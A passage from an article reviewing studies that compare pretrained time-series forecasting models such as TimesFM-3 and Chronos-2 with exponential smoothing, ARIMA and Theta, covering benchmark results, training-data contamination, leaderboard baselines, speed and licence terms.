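On simulated intermittent series with sales in 30% of periods, TimesFM-3 had a lower MASE than ETS, at 0.68 to 0.78 against 0.93 to 1.05, depending on the length of the series. But MASE favours forecasts of zero on such series, and always forecasting zero scored 0.67 to 0.72. On scaled squared error, which rewards forecasts of the mean, SBA (the corrected Croston method) did better than TimesFM-3, scoring 0.69 to 0.76 against 0.77 to 0.81. Averaging TimesFM-3's nine percentiles instead of taking the median brought it level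 with SBA. The plain average of the history did just as well, but these simulated sales had no drift or pattern that a more complex method could have used.

Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast the official 18-month test period of 1,000 monthly M4 series, each with at least 120 earlier values.

| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| Weighted combination, second in M4 | 0.831 |
| ES-RNN, the M4 winner | 0.848 |
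| TiRex, pretrained | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3, pretrained | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.900 |
| Theta | 0.926 |

Four entries from 2018 were ahead of every pretrained model. The comparison favours entries such as ES-RNN because they were fitted to the M4 histories and TimesFM-3 was not. The simple average of three classical methods was less than 1% behind TimesFM-3.

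The pretrained models had their largest advantage when histories were short. When every method received only the last 24 values, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.05, ETS 1.13 and the average of the three classical methods 1.10. With 48 values, the average matched TimesFM-3.

Short histories also make it harder to build prediction intervals. Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the errors of earlier forecasts, and a 95% interval needs at least 19 such errors. Achour and colleagues used the first 80% of each series to fit an average of ETS and two related methods, and the rest to collect errors. With 66 monthly values, this leaves 13 errors, while a pretrained model that reads 32 values and needs no fitting leaves 34. They found the pretrained models' intervals more reliable, especially when data were scarce. But they fitted the classical average only once, and a forecaster can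 collect more errors by refitting exponential smoothing at each forecast origin.

To test on data that TimesFM-3 could not have memorised, Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 monthly American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, using the preceding twenty years of data.

| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.572 | 0.455 |
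| Theta | 0.602 | 0.479 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 |

The differences between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods were not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's mean error, such as short-term interest rates, where it projected the 2024 cuts much too far.

### Customers of a marketplace

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) uses private data, which the developers of pretrained models are unlikely to have had. Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, an online marketplace that connects businesses with technicians. They forecast the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers for six months from each of eight origins. They compared 24 methods, six of them pretrained models, and a plain seasonal naive reference. The table shows some of the results by scaled squared error.

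| Rank | Method | Mean RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the customers | 0.806 |
| 3 | TimesFM-2.5 | 0.831 |
| 5 | IMAPA | 0.838 |
| 7 | Three-month exponentially weighted average | 0.850 |
| 8 | Chronos-2 | 0.852 |
| 10 | Theta | 0.868 |
| 14 | Automatic ETS | 0.879 |
| 15 | Chronos-Bolt | 0.880 |
| 23 | The company's own method | 1.090 |

IMAPA is itself a smoothing method. It adds up demand over blocks of several lengths, smooths each version and averages the results.

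The exponentially weighted average has no trend or seasonal component. Its $\alpha$ is 0.5 if "three-month" refers to the length of the equivalent moving average. Its error was 2% higher than that of TimesFM-2.5, and the difference between their average ranks was not significant. It also beat automatic ETS by 3%, which suggests that choosing a model for each short, erratic series added more noise than it removed.

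The company's own method, which adjusts last year's figure for recent momentum, ranked second of 19 on total sales but did badly on individual customers. A test on the total alone would have hidden this, because the total moved by only 7% of its average level in a typical month, compared with 32% for the median customer.

Islam and Mohammed repeated the comparison on monthly totals of the M5 data with twelve methods, five of them pretrained. For single products in single stores, a damped version of simple smoothing was the most accurate, narrowly ahead of the pretrained models TimesFM and FlowState. FlowState was best for total sales. M5 is public, so the pretrained models may have been trained on it, but that would have favoured them over the smoothing method.

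### Trend strength

Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, asked which series favour a pretrained model. After removing the season, the strength of a trend is

$$F = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(T+R)}\right)$$

where $T$ is the trend and $R$ the remainder. If the remainder has a variance of 1 and the trend and remainder together have a variance of 5, the strength is 0.8.

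Cherif forecast 36 public series from eight origins each and divided them into halves by trend strength. The table shows the mean MASE.

| Method | Weaker trends | Stronger trends |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt, small version | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Theta | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| Additive Holt-Winters | 1.67 | 1.64 |

Chronos-Bolt was significantly better than Holt-Winters on the weaker trends but not on the stronger ones. Simulated series suggested that this is because Chronos-Bolt projects less of a trend, which helps when the trend is doubtful. When the true trend was a straight line, Holt-Winters projected 102% of its slope and Chronos-Bolt 80%. On exponential growth, the figures were 98% and 36%.

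A damped trend does the same, but Cherif did not test one. The Holt-Winters method in the comparison always had an undamped trend, which earlier studies had found to overshoot. Two datasets also account for much of the gap between Holt-Winters and Chronos-Bolt on weaker trends. Over the eight datasets with the weakest trends, Holt-Winters's average error was more than twice that of Chronos-Bolt, but without those two it was 17% higher. On half-hourly electricity demand, Holt-Winters had a MASE of 5.67 and Chronos-Bolt 0.28, probably because Holt-Winters allows only one seasonal cycle. On readings from a gas furnace, the figures were 6.89 and 2.80.

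Cherif recommends classical methods for series with strong trends, but the evidence for this rule is weak. Chronos-Bolt still had the lower mean error on those series, and when Cherif tested a selection rule on datasets left out of its training, the rule did no better than always using the pretrained model. Other models may not share Chronos-Bolt's tendency to shrink trends, since TimesFM-3 exaggerated them in interest rates.

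### Test data in the training data

A pretrained model may have trained on the values that a forecaster holds back to test it. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* traced 401 datasets through the training and testing of 22 pretrained models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the models. Lag-Llama's developers trained it on Australian electricity demand data that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used as an unseen test set. Public archives also rename and rescale their data. One holds part of the same electricity data under another name, with the values divided by 1,000.

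Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, compared 137 datasets with the documented training sources of six models. The overlap ranged from 12 datasets for TimesFM-2.0 to 132 for the first version of Moirai. They also tried to detect overlap without documentation, by training a model briefly on a dataset and checking whether its error fell quickly while its weights hardly changed, compared with models that had never trained on time series. The results had a correlation of only 0.125 with the documented overlap. The test rarely gave false positives (97% of results on a newly collected benchmark showed no overlap), but its threshold was so cautious that finding no overlap is weak evidence that there is none.

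The leakage between related series described earlier can also affect pretrained models. In an experiment reported in *Rethinking Evaluation*, two versions of a small network learned from seven stock indices and some unrelated series, then forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. Neither was trained on the S&P 500. The first version's index data ended in December 2019 and the second's in December 2020. Until the start of May, the average error was 217 points for the first version and 190 for the second. Afterwards the two were equally accurate. To avoid this leakage, the test data must come from after the training period of every model compared.

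By this standard, the economic series from 2025 and 2026 are the best real test of TimesFM-3. The marketplace data overlap in time with some models' training, but they are private. ETS's mean error was 6% lower than TimesFM-3's on the economic series and 6% higher than TimesFM-2.5's on the marketplace data.

### Leaderboards and their baselines

Developers usually report results on public leaderboards. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) compares models across fields, frequencies and horizons, and provides a training collection that excludes its test data. It contains 23 datasets with more than 144,000 series, according to *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025). *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 forecasting tasks, 46 of which include outside variables such as prices or weather. Automatic ETS is a baseline on both leaderboards. According to Ebrahim and colleagues, Google reports that TimesFM-3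 is the top-ranked pretrained model on three public benchmarks.

In September 2026, pretrained models held the first six places among the 29 methods on fev-bench, so ETS and Theta could rank no higher than seventh. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists the six as TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0, followed by TabPFN-3.5. TabPFN-3.5 is a general model for tabular data that was not specially trained on time series. It forecasts by regression on calendar and seasonal features.

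The leaderboard's scores measure improvement over the seasonal naive forecast, which can make the gap to exponential smoothing look larger than it is. On the 1,000 M4 series, MASE was 29% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's for TimesFM-3 and 26% lower for automatic ETS. ETS also cannot use the outside variables that nearly half of the fev-bench tasks include. Contamination is a concern here too, since *Falcon-X* (2026) notes that fev-bench draws many of its tasks from GIFT-Eval and public competitions.

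Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, argue that developers often underreport the accuracy of statistical methods. The Amazon team trained several networks on 1.58 billion retail series and on artificial data, then compared them with automatic ARIMA and a combination of four automatic methods, including ETS and Theta. The 15 test datasets came from the M, M3 and M4 competitions and the tourism contest. They report that either ARIMA or the combination had the lowest error on 11 of the datasets. With TimesFM excluded because it had trained on M4, the statistical methods beat the best pretrained models by 8% on a score for the whole predicted distribution and by 20% on MASE.

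The count depends on which pretrained models one includes. The published small version of Chronos-Bolt had a lower distribution error than both statistical methods on all four yearly datasets. Olivares and colleagues discount this result because the model had also trained on M4. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer models in Ebrahim's M4 test did at least as well as the classical average.

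Olivares and colleagues also object that GIFT-Eval extends the horizons of the competition series to 10 or 15 times their original length, but for the hourly M4 series it uses the competition's own horizon of 48 hours.

### Cost, interpretability and licences

Pretrained models can now run faster than some statistical methods. Ebrahim and colleagues timed both kinds on 200 seasonal series of 96 values. At the speeds they measured, forecasting 100,000 such series on one processor core would take 15 minutes with Theta, three hours with automatic ETS and 66 hours with automatic ARIMA. TimesFM-3 would take 41 minutes on an ordinary graphics card, or 79 minutes using twelve processor threads. It keeps a file of about 1.3 gigabytes in memory, while a smoothing method stores a few numbers for each series. Islam and Mohammed found that the largest original Chronos model was about fifty times slower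 per series than the other pretrained models they tested.

A forecaster can explain an exponential smoothing forecast using its level, trend, seasonal indices and smoothing parameters. If Holt's method projects a one-time jump as growth, the forecaster can see the mistake in the inflated trend and correct it. When TimesFM-3 predicted a decline for series that had levelled off, Ebrahim and colleagues could not determine why. They suggest that the ability to explain a forecast may matter more than differences in accuracy where a regulator requires a company to justify its forecasts.

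Licence terms may rule out some pretrained models from the start. Google released the code of TimesFM-3 for any use, but its licence for the weights prohibits commercial and production use without a separate agreement. The weights of TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 have an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Exponential smoothing consists of published formulas that anyone can program.
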